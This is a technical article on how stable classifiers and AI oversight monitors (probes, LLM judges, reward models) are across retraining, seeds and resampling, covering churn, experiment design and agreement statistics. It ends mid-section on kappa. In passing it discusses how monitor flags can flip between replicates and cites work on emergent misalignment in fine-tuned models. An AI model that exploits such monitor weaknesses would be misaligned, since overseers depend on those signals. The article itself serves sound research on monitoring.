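# Stability of learned classifiers and oversight signals across retraining, seeds and resampling

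## What stability means and why accuracy does not show it

A classifier is a program that sorts items into classes, such as emails into spam and not spam, or loan applicants into likely and unlikely to repay. Most modern classifiers are learned, which means that an algorithm fits the sorting rule to labeled examples. Stability is the degree to which a classifier's label for a particular item would stay the same if the algorithm were run again with different examples from the same source or different random choices. Accuracy, the usual measure of a classifier, is the share of test items that it labels correctly. It does not show stability, because two classifiers with the same accuracy can still disagree on many individual items.

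Stability matters for the oversight of AI systems because developers often use classifiers to monitor them. Such a monitor may be an activation probe, a small classifier that takes as input the numbers passed between layers of the system's neural network. It may also be a language model instructed to grade the system's answers, a reward model that scores them, or a moderation classifier that detects forbidden content. The monitor's score or flag is an oversight signal, which people or automatic rules use to judge what the system is doing. People who act on the flag for a given transcript ought to know if it depends on the random seed set before training.

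### One model out of many

A binary classifier assigns one of two labels, such as "harmful" or "harmless". It usually computes a score for the item, commonly between 0 and 1, and flags the item if the score is at or above an operating threshold. If the threshold is 0.5, a score that moves from 0.49 to 0.51 between two trainings changes the label, while a move from 0.60 to 0.95 does not.

*Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (Cooper, Lee and colleagues, 2023) treats training as a learning process, a procedure with random ingredients that turns data into a classifier, and studies the distribution of classifiers the process could have produced. Here the process includes sampling the data, the random seed, tuning the settings and choosing the threshold, since any of these can change how a case is classified. Retraining means running the process again from the start, and each resulting model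 is a replicate. A team that trains once and deploys the result has made one draw from the distribution. Riley and Collins (2023), in *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods*, describe such a model as only an "example model", a phrase they borrow from the statistician Frank Harrell.

The seed is the number that fixes a training run's random choices, such as the initial weights of a neural network and the order of the training examples. The bootstrap imitates a fresh sample from the population when only one dataset exists. It draws a new dataset of the same size from the old one, with replacement, so some examples occur several times and roughly 37% do not occur at all.

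In a small demonstration, Cooper and colleagues used the bootstrap to train 100 logistic regressions, a simple kind of classifier, on resampled versions of COMPAS, a dataset about whether prisoners reoffend. They then compared the models' predictions for two people in the test set. All 100 models predicted that the first person would reoffend. The models split about evenly on the second person, whose prediction would therefore depend on which model happened to be chosen for use.

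Two quantities put numbers on this. Churn is the share of test items whose label differs between two models. Self-consistency belongs to a single item: it is the probability that two replicates give that item the same label. If a share $p$ of the possible models flags the item, two independent draws agree with probability

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 = 1 - 2p(1-p),$$

which is 1 for the first person in the demonstration and about 0.5, the minimum, for the second. One minus the average self-consistency over all items is the expected churn.

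### How far two equally accurate models can disagree

Run two binary classifiers, A and B, on the same test items. Let $a$ be the share of items that only A gets wrong, $b$ the share that only B gets wrong, and $w$ the share that both get wrong. With two labels there is only one wrong answer, so on the items in $w$ the classifiers agree. They disagree on the items in $a$ and $b$ and nowhere else. The error rates are $e_A = a + w$ and $e_B = b + w$, and therefore

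$$\text{churn} = a + b = e_A + e_B - 2w.$$

The shared errors $w$ can be as low as zero and can never exceed the smaller of the two error rates. Putting in these extremes gives the bounds:

$$|e_A - e_B| \;\le\; \text{churn} \;\le\; e_A + e_B.$$

Two models can disagree on an item only if at least one of them is wrong about it, so their disagreement rate can't exceed the sum of their error rates. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (Watson-Daniels, Calmon and colleagues, 2024) states this bound for binary classifiers, and *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues, 2021) shows that it also holds with more than two classes. If the error rates add up to more than 1, some errors must overlap and the maximum disagreement is lower than the sum, but this can't happen when both classifiers are right more than half the time.

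The algebra also explains why accuracy is such a poor guide. The difference in accuracy between the two models is $a - b$ in size, while churn is $a + b$. New mistakes and new corrections cancel in the first and add up in the second. For two models that are each 90% accurate on 1,000 test items, the accuracies fix the 100 errors apiece and leave the overlap open:

| How the errors overlap | Both wrong | Only A wrong | Only B wrong | Churn |
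|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical errors | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Half of the errors shared | 50 | 50 | 50 | 10% |
| Statistically independent errors | 10 | 90 | 90 | 18% |
| No shared errors | 0 | 100 | 100 | 20% |

*Launch and Iterate* (Cormier, Milani Fard and colleagues, 2016) considers an old model with 90% accuracy and a successor with 91%. Churn, the share of predicted labels that change between the two, can be anywhere from 1% to 19%. At 1%, every changed label is an improvement, and a team needs to check about 10 of them to establish statistically that the new model is better. At 19%, it needs to check almost 1,000.

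Real models fall at different points within the bounds. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, trained the language model RoBERTa-large with five different seeds on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. Average accuracy was 85.05%, so the bounds allow churn of up to about 30%. Actual churn was only 5.2%, since the runs agreed on 94.78% of the questions. Churn was low because the runs mostly made the same mistakes. Any two runs were both right on 82.44% of the questions and therefore both wrong on 12.3%, out of an error rate of 15%.

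For image classifiers, by contrast, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, found that two networks trained on the same pictures with different seeds typically disagreed at a rate between three quarters of their error rate and the full error rate. Bhojanapalli and colleagues report a similar result on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes, with about 8% churn at 91.7% accuracy, which is an error rate of 8.3%. On nine chemistry benchmarks, Prastalo and Jablonka (2026), in *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, found that accuracy differed by 1.3 to 4.2 points between retrainings, while 8.0 to 21.8% of the predicted labels differed. A reader who knows only a model's accuracy cannot tell how many of its predictions would change with retraining, and finding out requires training at least a second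 model and comparing the two.

Differences in test accuracy between training runs can mislead. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, found that repeated runs of standard image networks varied substantially in accuracy on their test sets but very little on the distribution from which the test sets came. This suggests that a seed that scores unusually well on one test set has usually not produced a better model.

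### Stability is not correctness, calibration or robustness

Bhojanapalli and colleagues point out that a learning algorithm without any randomness has zero churn when it is rerun on the same data, whatever its accuracy. A classifier can also be stable and wrong. Suppose a monitor checks transcripts of which 2% are harmful, and training always produces a model that flags nothing. Churn is zero and accuracy is 98%, but the monitor misses every harmful transcript. Low churn is therefore not evidence that a classifier's outputs are correct, and the BoolQ runs show a milder form of the same problem.

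The opposite case, good on average and unstable on individuals, comes from medicine. Riley, Pate and colleagues (2023), in *Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness*, built a model of the risk of dying within 30 days of a heart attack from the records of 500 patients, of whom 35 had died. They then rebuilt it on 500 bootstrap samples. The c-statistic, the usual summary of performance, varied little, and 95% of the rebuilt models scored between 0.77 and 0.82. It is the proportion of pairs of one patient who died and one who survived in which the model gives the higher risk to the one who died. Yet for a patient whose risk was 0.2 according to the original model, the rebuilt models' estimates ranged from about 0 to 0.8. The instability depended on the sample size. With the full dataset of 40,830 patients, the range for a patient with the same original estimate shrank to between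 0.15 and 0.25.

A classifier can be calibrated without being stable. It is calibrated if its scores match the observed frequencies, so that about 80% of the items it scores at 0.8 belong to the positive class. Calibration is measured over groups of items with similar scores, and two replicates can group the items differently. Both can therefore be calibrated even if one gives a patient 0.2 and the other gives the same patient 0.6. However, Riley and Collins found that unstable risk estimates tend to be miscalibrated in new data, so the two properties are related in practice.

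Jiang and colleagues also proved a precise link between churn and error, but it concerns the whole collection of replicates. Suppose that among the items that 70% of replicates label positive, 70% are in fact positive, and likewise for every other percentage. A randomly chosen replicate then errs on those items with probability 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, and two randomly chosen replicates disagree with the same probability. Under this condition, expected churn equals expected error. The BoolQ runs evidently do not meet it, since their churn is a third of their error rate. They agree far more often than their accuracy would warrant, so anyone who took their agreement for reliability would be overconfident.

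Stability also differs from robustness to altered inputs. A robustness test changes the input to a fixed model, for instance by rewording a message or adding a typo, whereas a stability test changes the model and keeps the input the same. A monitor could be perfectly stable across retrainings and still miss a harmful request when someone paraphrases it.

Stability across retraining means that another sample from the same population, drawn at the same time, would have led to the same answers. Change in the data over time is a separate problem. Cormier and colleagues note that the population a classifier serves may evolve until a fixed test set no longer represents it. A frozen model can then get worse even though none of its old verdicts change.

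### The changes under which one can ask for stability

"Stable" means little until someone names the change. Five kinds matter for classifiers and oversight signals.

1. A new sample of training data from the same population. The bootstrap imitates this change, and the two medical papers concern nothing else.

2. A new seed with the data held fixed. In *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness* (2026), where the experimenters fine-tuned 200 language models per dataset, the seed controlled the order of the examples, the initial weights of the final classification layer, and dropout, the random switching-off of neurons during training. Some methods barely react to it. Logistic regression is in effect deterministic once the training set is fixed, according to *Performance Consistency of Learning Methods for Information Retrieval Tasks* (2025), whereas random forests, which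 average many decision trees, resample data and features at random and do depend on the seed.

3. A new numerical setting, such as different hardware or weights stored with fewer digits. Bhojanapalli and colleagues fixed the initial weights and the order of the data. On ordinary processors this brought churn down to zero. On graphics processors, whose arithmetic is not exactly repeatable, 3.7% of the labels still differed from run to run.

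4. Repeated sampling of a generative judge. A language model that grades answers usually produces its text by random draws, so the same judge with the same instructions can pass an answer once and fail it the next time. Nobody has retrained anything. Self-consistency keeps its meaning here, with two sampled verdicts in place of two replicates.

5. An update of the monitored model. The monitor stays frozen while the system it watches changes, and a probe may then receive different internal activations for the very same text. The resulting loss of performance goes by the name of staleness. This kind needs the most care in interpretation, because the system's behaviour may have changed too, and then a new verdict may be the right one.

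Stability under one kind of change does not guarantee stability under another. Work on predictive multiplicity, which *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) defines as the ability of a prediction problem to admit competing models with conflicting predictions, typically holds the data fixed and varies the model. Watson-Daniels and colleagues tested how well these conflicts anticipate the effect of new data, using neural networks on two lending datasets and one of census records. Conflicts among models trained on the same data identified 73 to 91% of the items whose predictions flipped when 5% of the training set changed. They are useful as an early warning, but when the training set doubled, they identified only 44 to 68% of the flips.

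### Why an overseer cares about single verdicts

Whether instability is a problem depends on how the predictions are used. Riley and colleagues give the example of doctors who prescribe statins to everyone whose estimated cardiovascular risk exceeds 10%. This policy may well lower the national rate of heart disease even if a different sample of data would have put some patients on the other side of the threshold. Large variation in a patient's estimated risk also does no harm if the estimate always stays on the same side of the threshold. A patient whose estimate ranges from 30% to 100% gets the same prescription every time.

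Riley and Collins distinguish stability in the average estimate, in the distribution of estimates, in estimates for subgroups and in estimates for individuals. Stability for individuals is by far the hardest to achieve. In a simulation with training sets of 100 people, 95% of the models estimated an average risk between about 0.42 and 0.58, against a true value of 0.5. For one person whose true risk was about 0.5, the estimates ranged from 0.14 to 0.85.

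Averages are enough for an overseer who only wants to know how often an AI system misbehaves, but not for one who blocks an action, suspends an account or opens an investigation because of a single flag. The justification for such a step is that this particular transcript was bad, and a replicate that could equally well have been deployed might not have flagged it. Because flags are also rare, a large share of them can change even when churn is low. Suppose that two replicates each flag 1,000 of 100,000 transcripts and that churn between them is 1%. They agree on 99% of the transcripts, but the 1,000 labels that differ are 500 flags that vanished and 500 that are new, so half of the flagged cases have changed.

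## Setting up the retraining experiment

A retraining experiment measures churn and self-consistency by running the learning process many times and comparing the replicates. The result depends on what the experimenter lets vary between runs.

Riley and Collins set out the experiment in seven steps for clinical models, and Cooper and colleagues and Prastalo and Jablonka follow similar protocols. Adapted to a monitor with an operating threshold, the procedure is:

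1. Reserve a test set on which no replicate will train, and keep it the same throughout.
2. Decide what may vary between replicates: the training data, the seed or both.
3. Draw the new training set, the new seed or both. A new training set should be as large as the original.
4. Run the whole learning process from the start, including any feature selection, tuning, calibration and threshold choice.
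5. Store the score that the replicate gives each test item, along with its threshold, its seed and the list of its training items.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until there are enough replicates.
7. Compare the replicates item by item.

Training sets have to keep the original size because instability depends strongly on sample size, as it did in the heart-attack models. The experiment should also store scores, because labels alone don't show how much an item's score changed between retrained models.

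It also helps to check that the classifier has learned something. Prastalo and Jablonka required accuracy at least five points above that of always predicting the most common class, and five of their seventeen datasets did not meet this requirement. For a monitor of rare events, the share of harmful items it detects is a better check than accuracy.

### Keeping test items out of training

Cooper and colleagues split the data first and then resample only the training part. Drawing a bootstrap sample before splitting will put copies of the same item in both the training and test sets. Near-copies, such as two turns of one conversation, cause a similar problem. Replicates that have all trained on a copy or near-copy of a test item tend to agree about that item, which makes the classifier look more stable than it would be on new material. Choosing the threshold on the test set also leaks test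 information.

A less obvious leak occurs inside the replicates. Suppose the settings for each replicate are tuned by five-fold cross-validation, which divides the training set into five parts and validates on each in turn. In a bootstrap sample, a given row has on average one other copy, and that copy falls into a different part with probability 0.8. The probability that the rows used for fitting include at least one copy is therefore about $1 - e^{-0.8} = 0.55$. The model has then been fitted to copies of more than half of the validation rows, so tuning favours settings that let it memorise. Assigning original items to the five parts, instead of individual rows, prevents this by keeping all copies of an item together.

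Riley and Collins apply every bootstrap model to all the patients in the original dataset, with no separate test set, so each model scores many patients it was trained on. This saves data and probably does little harm when the model is a simple regression and there are many patients. With a flexible neural network, however, the replicates could agree just because they had memorised the same training labels. If data are too scarce for a test set, it is safer to score each item only with the replicates whose bootstrap samples left it out.

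Ordinary cross-validation can't replace the experiment because it scores each item with only one model, so there is no second score to compare. Cooper and colleagues add that cross-validation's error estimates are unreliable when models vary a lot.

### Repeating tuning and threshold choice

A common shortcut is to tune once on the full dataset and reuse the settings in every replicate, but this leaves out any variation that comes from the tuning itself. Riley and Collins trained random forests on data from 752 heart-attack patients, rebuilt them on bootstrap samples, and measured how far the new risk estimates were from the original ones. The average difference was 0.019 with tree depth fixed at three and 0.047 with the software's default settings. Automated tuning made the estimates more unstable than either, because each bootstrap sample could lead to different settings.

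The same goes for random splits within the process. When Riley and Collins added a recalibration step, they set aside a random 300 of the 752 patients for it and redrew this split for every replicate. The average difference rose from 0.019 to 0.045, mainly because fewer patients were left to train the forest.

Thresholds need particular care in oversight. If a team sets its threshold so that 1% of 1,000 harmless validation transcripts are flagged, the threshold depends on the ten or so highest scores, and another thousand transcripts would give a different threshold. An experiment that holds the threshold fixed misses every label change caused by this variation.

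Tuning outside the loop is legitimate if the team will keep the same settings whenever it retrains, but the result applies only to that narrower process. Some steps are hard to automate, as Riley and Collins concede, and may require a compromise. If a person reads the first model's errors and rewrites the labeling instructions, a script can't repeat that a hundred times, so the experiment measures only the stability of the remaining steps.

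### Choosing what may vary

The bootstrap is the usual way to vary the data. A bootstrap sample consists of $N$ draws from $N$ items. Each draw misses a particular item with probability $1 - 1/N$, so all of them miss it with probability

$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\right)^N \approx e^{-1} \approx 0.368.$$

A bootstrap sample contains a given item with probability 0.632, so on average it holds about 63% of the distinct items, and the rest of its rows are repeats. Two independent samples both contain the item with probability $0.632^2 \approx 0.40$, so on average they share about 40% of the original items.

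The averages of bootstrap samples vary about as much as the averages of fresh samples of size $N$. The same is not guaranteed for classifiers trained on those samples. A replicate trained on 63% of the distinct items has less varied training data than a model trained on a real new sample, and a flexible learner may be less stable as a result.

Subsampling without replacement avoids the repeats. Each replicate trains on a random fraction $f$ of the data, and any two replicates share a fraction $f^2$ of the dataset. The variance of a subsample's average is $(1-f)/f$ times that of a fresh sample of size $N$. At $f = 0.8$ this ratio is a quarter, so the averages spread half as widely as they should. At $f = 0.5$ the variance is right, but each classifier trains on half the data, which changes the learning process under test. When Prastalo and Jablonka cut the training pool of one chemistry dataset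 from 968 molecules to 200, churn rose from 16.1% to 18.2%, though not steadily.

| What changes between replicates | Share of the dataset in both training sets | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Seed only | 100% | Leaves out variation from the data |
| Bootstrap sample, same seed | About 40% | Repeated items, and no variation from the seed |
| Bootstrap sample and seed | About 40% | Cannot separate the two sources |
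| 80% subsample, same seed | 64% | Overlap too large, so variation is too small |
| Fresh sample from the population | Little or none | Cost of collecting and labeling new data |

Varying data and seed together is the best default, since both would change if the team collected its data again and trained a new monitor. Varying only the seed measures a narrower kind of stability, which matters when a team retrains on an unchanged dataset.

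### Resampling by group

The bootstrap assumes that the units it draws are independent, but rows of a dataset often aren't. Ten turns from one conversation share a user and a topic, and a hundred synthetic prompts from one template share most of their wording. The experimenter should draw together any rows that would arrive together in a new sample, which in these cases means whole conversations or whole templates. If a new round of labeling would employ other people, then annotators are also part of the sample. Drawing annotators, each with all the rows they labeled, shows how much the classifier depends on them.

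Ignoring groups can make standard errors much too small. With $m$ rows per group and a correlation of $\rho$ between rows of the same group, the variance of an average is $1 + (m-1)\rho$ times what it would be for independent rows. With ten rows per conversation and a correlation of 0.5, this factor is 5.5, so a standard error that treats the rows as independent is less than half what it should be.

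*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) provides an extreme example. One of its evaluations contains 5,200 graded answers to only 8 distinct questions, or 650 per question. If answers to the same question carried no independent information, treating all 5,200 as independent would make intervals about 25 times too narrow. Nadaf therefore treats the prompt as the unit of analysis. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) similarly averages five runs on a question into one value before resampling, so that they don't count as five separate questions.

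Resampling by group is still unreliable when there are few groups. A bootstrap sample of eight templates contains only about five different ones on average, and the replicates will differ greatly depending on which templates they include. That instability may be real, but eight templates are too few to estimate it well.

### How many replicates

The number of replicates depends on whether the result is about single items or about the whole test set. Suppose that a share $p$ of all possible models would flag an item. With $B$ independent replicates, the observed share has a standard error of

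$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{B}}.$$

If a retrained model has probability $p = 0.3$ of flagging an item, the standard error of the estimated flag rate is 0.145 with 10 replicates and 0.046 with 100. Ten replicates are too few to say much about such an item. In 15% of ten-replicate experiments, at least half of the replicates would flag it, although 70% of possible models would not.

Unanimity among ten replicates is weak evidence too. An item that a quarter of all possible models would flag gets ten identical "harmless" labels about 6% of the time, and a large test set may contain many such items. The last column below gives the share of dissenting models at which all replicates would still agree 5% of the time.

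| Replicates | Published use | Standard error at $p = 0.3$ | Dissent that unanimity could hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Prastalo and Jablonka | 0.145 | 26% |
| 101 | Cooper and colleagues | 0.046 | 2.9% |
| 200 | Minimum in Riley and Collins | 0.032 | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | Example in Riley and Collins | 0.014 | 0.3% |

Cooper and colleagues cite a textbook recommendation of 50 to 200 replicates and repeat their 101 training runs on ten different train/test splits. Prastalo and Jablonka mostly compare average churn between methods. Ten replicates are more defensible for that purpose, because errors on single items partly cancel when averaged over the test set.

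Small numbers of replicates also call for the right formula. If $B_1$ replicates flag an item and $B_0$ do not, Cooper and colleagues estimate its self-consistency as

$$1 - \frac{2B_0B_1}{B(B-1)},$$

which is the share of pairs that agree. With three flags among ten replicates, 21 of the 45 pairs disagree, and the estimate is 0.53. Putting 0.3 into $p^2 + (1-p)^2$ gives 0.58 instead. That is too high, because it also counts each replicate as agreeing with itself.

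Available compute usually determines how many replicates a team can train. An activation probe is small enough to train a thousand times on stored activations, while few teams can fine-tune a large reward model even a hundred times. A team with only five or ten replicates can still report average churn, but it should be reluctant to call any single item stable.

### Crossing data samples with seeds

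An experiment that changes the data and seed together measures only their combined effect. A crossed design separates the two effects by training one model for every combination of several data samples and seeds. Ten data samples and five seeds give 50 models, which form 1,225 pairs. The two models share their data in 100 of these pairs, their seed in 225, and neither in 900.

Write the label of a test item as 1 for a flag and 0 otherwise, and split its variance across models into a part due to the data ($\sigma_D^2$), a part due to the seed ($\sigma_S^2$) and an interaction ($\sigma_{DS}^2$). The interaction is the part that depends on the particular combination, as when a seed leads to an unusual model with one data sample and not with another. The squared difference between two labels is 1 if they disagree and 0 if they agree, so its average is the churn. Averaged over the test items,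 this gives

$$\begin{aligned}
C_{\text{same data}} &= 2(\sigma_S^2 + \sigma_{DS}^2),\\
C_{\text{same seed}} &= 2(\sigma_D^2 + \sigma_{DS}^2),\\
C_{\text{neither}} &= 2(\sigma_D^2 + \sigma_S^2 + \sigma_{DS}^2).
\end{aligned}$$

Subtracting churn rates separates the effects of the data, the seed and their interaction. Suppose churn is 4% between models that share only their data, 10% between models that share only their seed, and 12% between models that share neither. The data then account for 12 − 4 = 8 points, the seed for 12 − 10 = 2 points, and the interaction for the remaining 2. The same subtraction works with squared differences between scores. Even ten data samples give only a rough estimate of the data's share, and with fewer samples the estimates can be negative.

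Interactions between factors can be too large to ignore. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) splits the variance in its results by which classifier is in use and how the incoming data change. The classifier accounted for 25% of the variance, the type of change for 24% and their interaction for 19%, with a residual of 33%. To put intervals on these shares, the experimenters resampled their 20 seeds as whole clusters, because each seed had contributed several observations.

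Using the same seed with two different datasets can produce the same initial weights, but "the same order of examples" means little when the examples differ. If nothing carries over from one dataset to the next, it is simpler to use new seeds for each data sample and report one figure for all the variation that remains when the data stay fixed. A later section covers the evidence on which source of variation is usually largest.

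### Intervals that omit retraining variance

Many evaluations estimate the uncertainty in a result by resampling the test items. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), a benchmark for misbehaviour in fine-tuned language models, computes 95% intervals from 300 resamples of the items for each measurement. Because the trained models stay fixed, these intervals show how a result might change with different test items, but not with another training run.

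Nadaf gives this reason for adding a seed-variance term. The paper is about emergent misalignment, in which a language model fine-tuned on narrow bad data, such as insecure code, starts to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. One experiment tested whether a fixed amount of bad data does more damage when it covers four subjects. Nadaf compared a model trained on all four together with a merged model, made by adding up the weight changes of four single-subject models. Averaged over 52 prompts, the log-probability of misaligned answers rose by 12.6 nats (natural-log units) more in the jointly trained model than in the merged one.

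Both sides of that subtraction come out of separate training runs, so both bring in retraining noise. For two conditions A and B with $S_A$ and $S_B$ training runs, the squared standard error of a difference is approximately

$$SE_{\text{items}}^2 + \frac{\sigma_A^2}{S_A} + \frac{\sigma_B^2}{S_B},$$

where $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$ are the standard deviations between runs. A bootstrap over prompts estimates only the first term. The jointly trained model had three seeds, but the single-subject models behind the merged one had one each, and a single run offers no estimate of its own variance. Nadaf pooled the standard deviation from all conditions with more than one seed, which came to 0.21 nats, and assumed that it held for the others as well.

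The interval runs from 9.3 to 16.0 nats. Its width implies a standard error of about 1.7 nats, eight times the pooled figure, so retraining noise seems to add little to the uncertainty. This assumes that the single-seed conditions vary as much as the rest, which we can't confirm with only one seed for each.

In other experiments, leaving out the seeds matters more. *Longer Records, Broader Invariance* (2026), which studies models trained on long-running records of people and households, draws both participants and seeds with replacement in every resample. Without the seeds, its intervals would be about a fifth narrower, so seeds contribute about 36% of the variance. In *Commutator Memory* (2026), a study of steering language models, each of six comparisons had three seeds with ten trials each. All six intervals excluded zero when the bootstrap treated the 30 trials as independent, but only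 three did when it drew whole seeds.

*Commutator Memory* rightly does not present the seed-based intervals as formal 95% intervals, because resampling cannot make up for having only three training runs. With three seeds, a resample consists of the lowest one three times over with probability 1/27, or 3.7%. Since this is more than 2.5%, the lower end of a 95% interval for the average is the lowest seed's result, and by the same reasoning the upper end is the highest seed's result.

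Another mistake is to treat pairs of replicates as independent observations. Ten replicates form 45 pairs, but each replicate belongs to nine of them, so one odd training run affects nine pairs. If the differences between pairs come mainly from such runs, an interval that assumes 45 independent values is about three times too narrow. It is better to leave out one replicate at a time, recalculate churn from the remaining 36 pairs, and compute the standard error from the spread of the ten results.

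Prastalo and Jablonka resampled the 45 pairs to get an interval for churn, which was 15.6 to 16.7% for BACE, a dataset of molecules that may inhibit an enzyme. When they repeated the experiment with two other splits into training and test data, churn was 12.5% and 18.1%. Both values are far outside the interval, which doesn't account for the choice of test molecules or training pool. Anyone who wants to state how unstable a classifier is beyond one test set should repeat the experiment on several splits.

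### What the bootstrap cannot imitate

A bootstrap sample contains only items that the team has already collected, so a form of misuse that is absent from the data is absent from every replicate. If a form of misuse occurs three times in the training data, about 5% of bootstrap samples will miss it, and the others will draw only on the same three examples. A newly collected sample might contain three quite different ones.

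Riley and Collins could avoid this limit in their simulation because they had written the rule that generated the data. They drew a fresh training set for each of 1,000 models and applied every model to the same 100,000 simulated people. With real data, a team would have to collect a second dataset, or cut a very large one into separate parts and accept smaller training sets.

Neither method covers a population other than the one the training data came from. Prastalo and Jablonka state that their churn figures do not describe stability when the deployment domain differs from the training population, which must be measured separately. If a monitor is trained only on English transcripts, every bootstrap sample will also be English. The stored replicates can be run on Portuguese transcripts to see whether they agree there, but finding out how a monitor trained on Portuguese transcripts would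 label the same cases requires collecting that training data and training one.

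## Measuring agreement between labels

The retraining experiment produces a table of labels with one row per test item and one column per replicate. An agreement statistic summarizes that table as a single number. Statisticians devised most of these statistics for human raters, for instance to check whether two psychiatrists would give the same patients the same diagnosis, but the same formulas work for replicates. The statistics can give very different values for the same labels, mainly because they are based on different assumptions about how often two raters would agree by chance.

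Suppose two replicates of a monitor, A and B, label the same 10,000 messages. Each flags 100 of them, and they have 60 flags in common.

| | B flags | B does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flags | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| A does not flag | 40 | 9,860 | 9,900 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Let $n_{11}$ be the number of messages that both A and B flag, $n_{10}$ the number that only A flags, $n_{01}$ the number that only B flags, $n_{00}$ the number that neither flags, and $n$ the total number of messages.

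### Proportions without a correction for chance

Raw agreement is the share of items with the same label from both models:

$$\frac{n_{11} + n_{00}}{n} = \frac{60 + 9{,}860}{10{,}000} = 0.992.$$

Churn is the remaining 0.8%. Agreement and churn are both measured over the whole test set. Neither model flags 9,860 of the 9,920 messages they agree on, so the two figures contain little information about the flags.

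Self-consistency applies the same idea to a single item and any number of replicates. With 80 flags among 101 replicates, the estimate from Cooper and colleagues is

$$1 - \frac{2B_0B_1}{B(B-1)} = 1 - \frac{2 \cdot 21 \cdot 80}{101 \cdot 100} \approx 0.67,$$

where $B_1$ counts the replicates that flag the item and $B_0$ the rest. Since the minimum is about 0.5, this is a low value, even though 79% of the replicates gave the item the same label. With only two replicates an item scores either 0 or 1, and the average over the 10,000 messages is again 0.992.

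Positive agreement leaves out the messages that neither model flags:

$$\frac{2n_{11}}{2n_{11} + n_{10} + n_{01}} = \frac{120}{200} = 0.60.$$

The two models raised 200 flags between them. Positive agreement is the probability that a flag drawn at random from those 200 has a counterpart in the other model. Jaccard overlap starts from the 140 messages with at least one flag and gives the share that both models flagged:

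$$\frac{n_{11}}{n_{11} + n_{10} + n_{01}} = \frac{60}{140} = 0.43.$$

If positive agreement is $P$, Jaccard overlap is $P/(2-P)$. The two measures always rank pairs of models in the same order, but Jaccard is usually lower for the same labels, so readers need to know which one a paper reports.

For someone acting on flags, the plainest description is that 40% of A's flags are missing from B. If the two models flag different numbers of messages, this share depends on which model is compared against the other. If B had flagged only 60 messages, all of them among A's 100, then 40% of A's flags would be missing from B and none of B's would be missing from A. Positive agreement would be 0.75, which describes neither direction well.

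### Subtracting the agreement expected by chance

Two models that each flagged 100 messages at random would still agree on about 98% of the 10,000. Chance-corrected statistics subtract this expected agreement and rescale the rest, so that 1 means full agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce. With observed agreement $p_o$ and chance agreement $p_e$, their common form is

$$\frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

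The best known is Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960. Its model of chance is that each rater keeps its own flag rate but labels items independently of the other. If A and B flag shares $p_A$ and $p_B$ of the messages, then

$$p_e = p_A p_B + (1-p_A)(1-p_B) = 0.01^2 + 0.99^2 = 0.9802,$$

$$\kappa = \frac{0.992 - 0.9802}{1 - 0.9802} \approx 0.60.$$

Kappa is also one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. Independent models with these flag rates would disagree on 1.98% of messages. The actual models disagree on 0.8%, about 40% as many, so kappa is about 0.60. When both models have the same flag rate $p$, kappa equals $1 - \text{churn}/(2p(1-p))$ and positive agreement equals $1 - \text{churn}/(2p)$. For rare flags, $1-p$ is close to 1, so the two statistics are nearly equal.

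Scott's pi (1955) differs from kappa only in that it pools both raters' labels into an average flag rate $\bar p$ and sets $p_e = \bar p^2 + (1-\bar p)^2$. Pooling suits replicates well because A and B are two draws from the same learning process and differ only by chance. In the example, A and B have the same flag rate, so pi and kappa are equal.

Fleiss' kappa, which Joseph Fleiss published in 1971, extends Scott's pi to any number of raters, in spite of its name. Its observed agreement is the share of agreeing pairs of raters for each item, averaged over items. For two labels this is exactly the average self-consistency, so Fleiss' kappa is average self-consistency corrected for chance:

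$$\kappa_F = \frac{\overline{SC} - \bar p^2 - (1-\bar p)^2}{1 - \bar p^2 - (1-\bar p)^2}.$$

Suppose a third replicate, C, also flags 100 messages and shares 60 with A and 60 with B. Every pair agrees on 99.2% of the messages, and Fleiss' kappa is still 0.60, but the number of messages that all three flag can be anywhere from 20 to 60. A team that wants to know how many flags would survive a unanimity rule has to count them, because an average over pairs does not determine that number.

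Krippendorff's alpha, named after the communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff, works with disagreement:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}, \qquad D_e = \frac{2N_1N_0}{N(N-1)}.$$

Here $N$ is the total number of labels across all replicates, of which $N_1$ are flags and $N_0$ are not. The disagreement expected by chance, $D_e$, is the probability that two labels drawn at random from this pool without replacement differ. The observed disagreement $D_o$ is the share of disagreeing pairs for each item, averaged with weights equal to the number of labels the item received. For A and B, $D_o$ is the churn. Their pool holds 200 flags among 20,000 labels, so $D_e \approx 0.0198$ and alpha is 0.60. On a complete table with two labels, alpha differs from Fleiss' kappa only by a small correction for sample size. Alpha has advantages when the table is incomplete or the grades are ordered.

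### The kappa paradox

The clinical researchers Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti described two paradoxes of kappa in 1990. The better known is that kappa can be low despite high raw agreement when one class is much more common than the other. *Clinicians are right not to like Cohen's κ* gives two examples, and in both, two rheumatologists agree on 38 of 46 patients. Kappa is 0.63 when they judge that 37% of the patients got worse, and lower when they judge that 80% did.

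Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, gives an extreme example in which two raters classify 125 people as positive or negative. Both raters call 118 people positive, only the first calls another 5 positive, and only the second calls the remaining 2 positive, so they never agree on a negative. Raw agreement is 94.4%, but Scott's pi is −0.03 and Cohen's kappa is −0.02. Gwet considers these values counterintuitive because the raters agree about nearly everyone.

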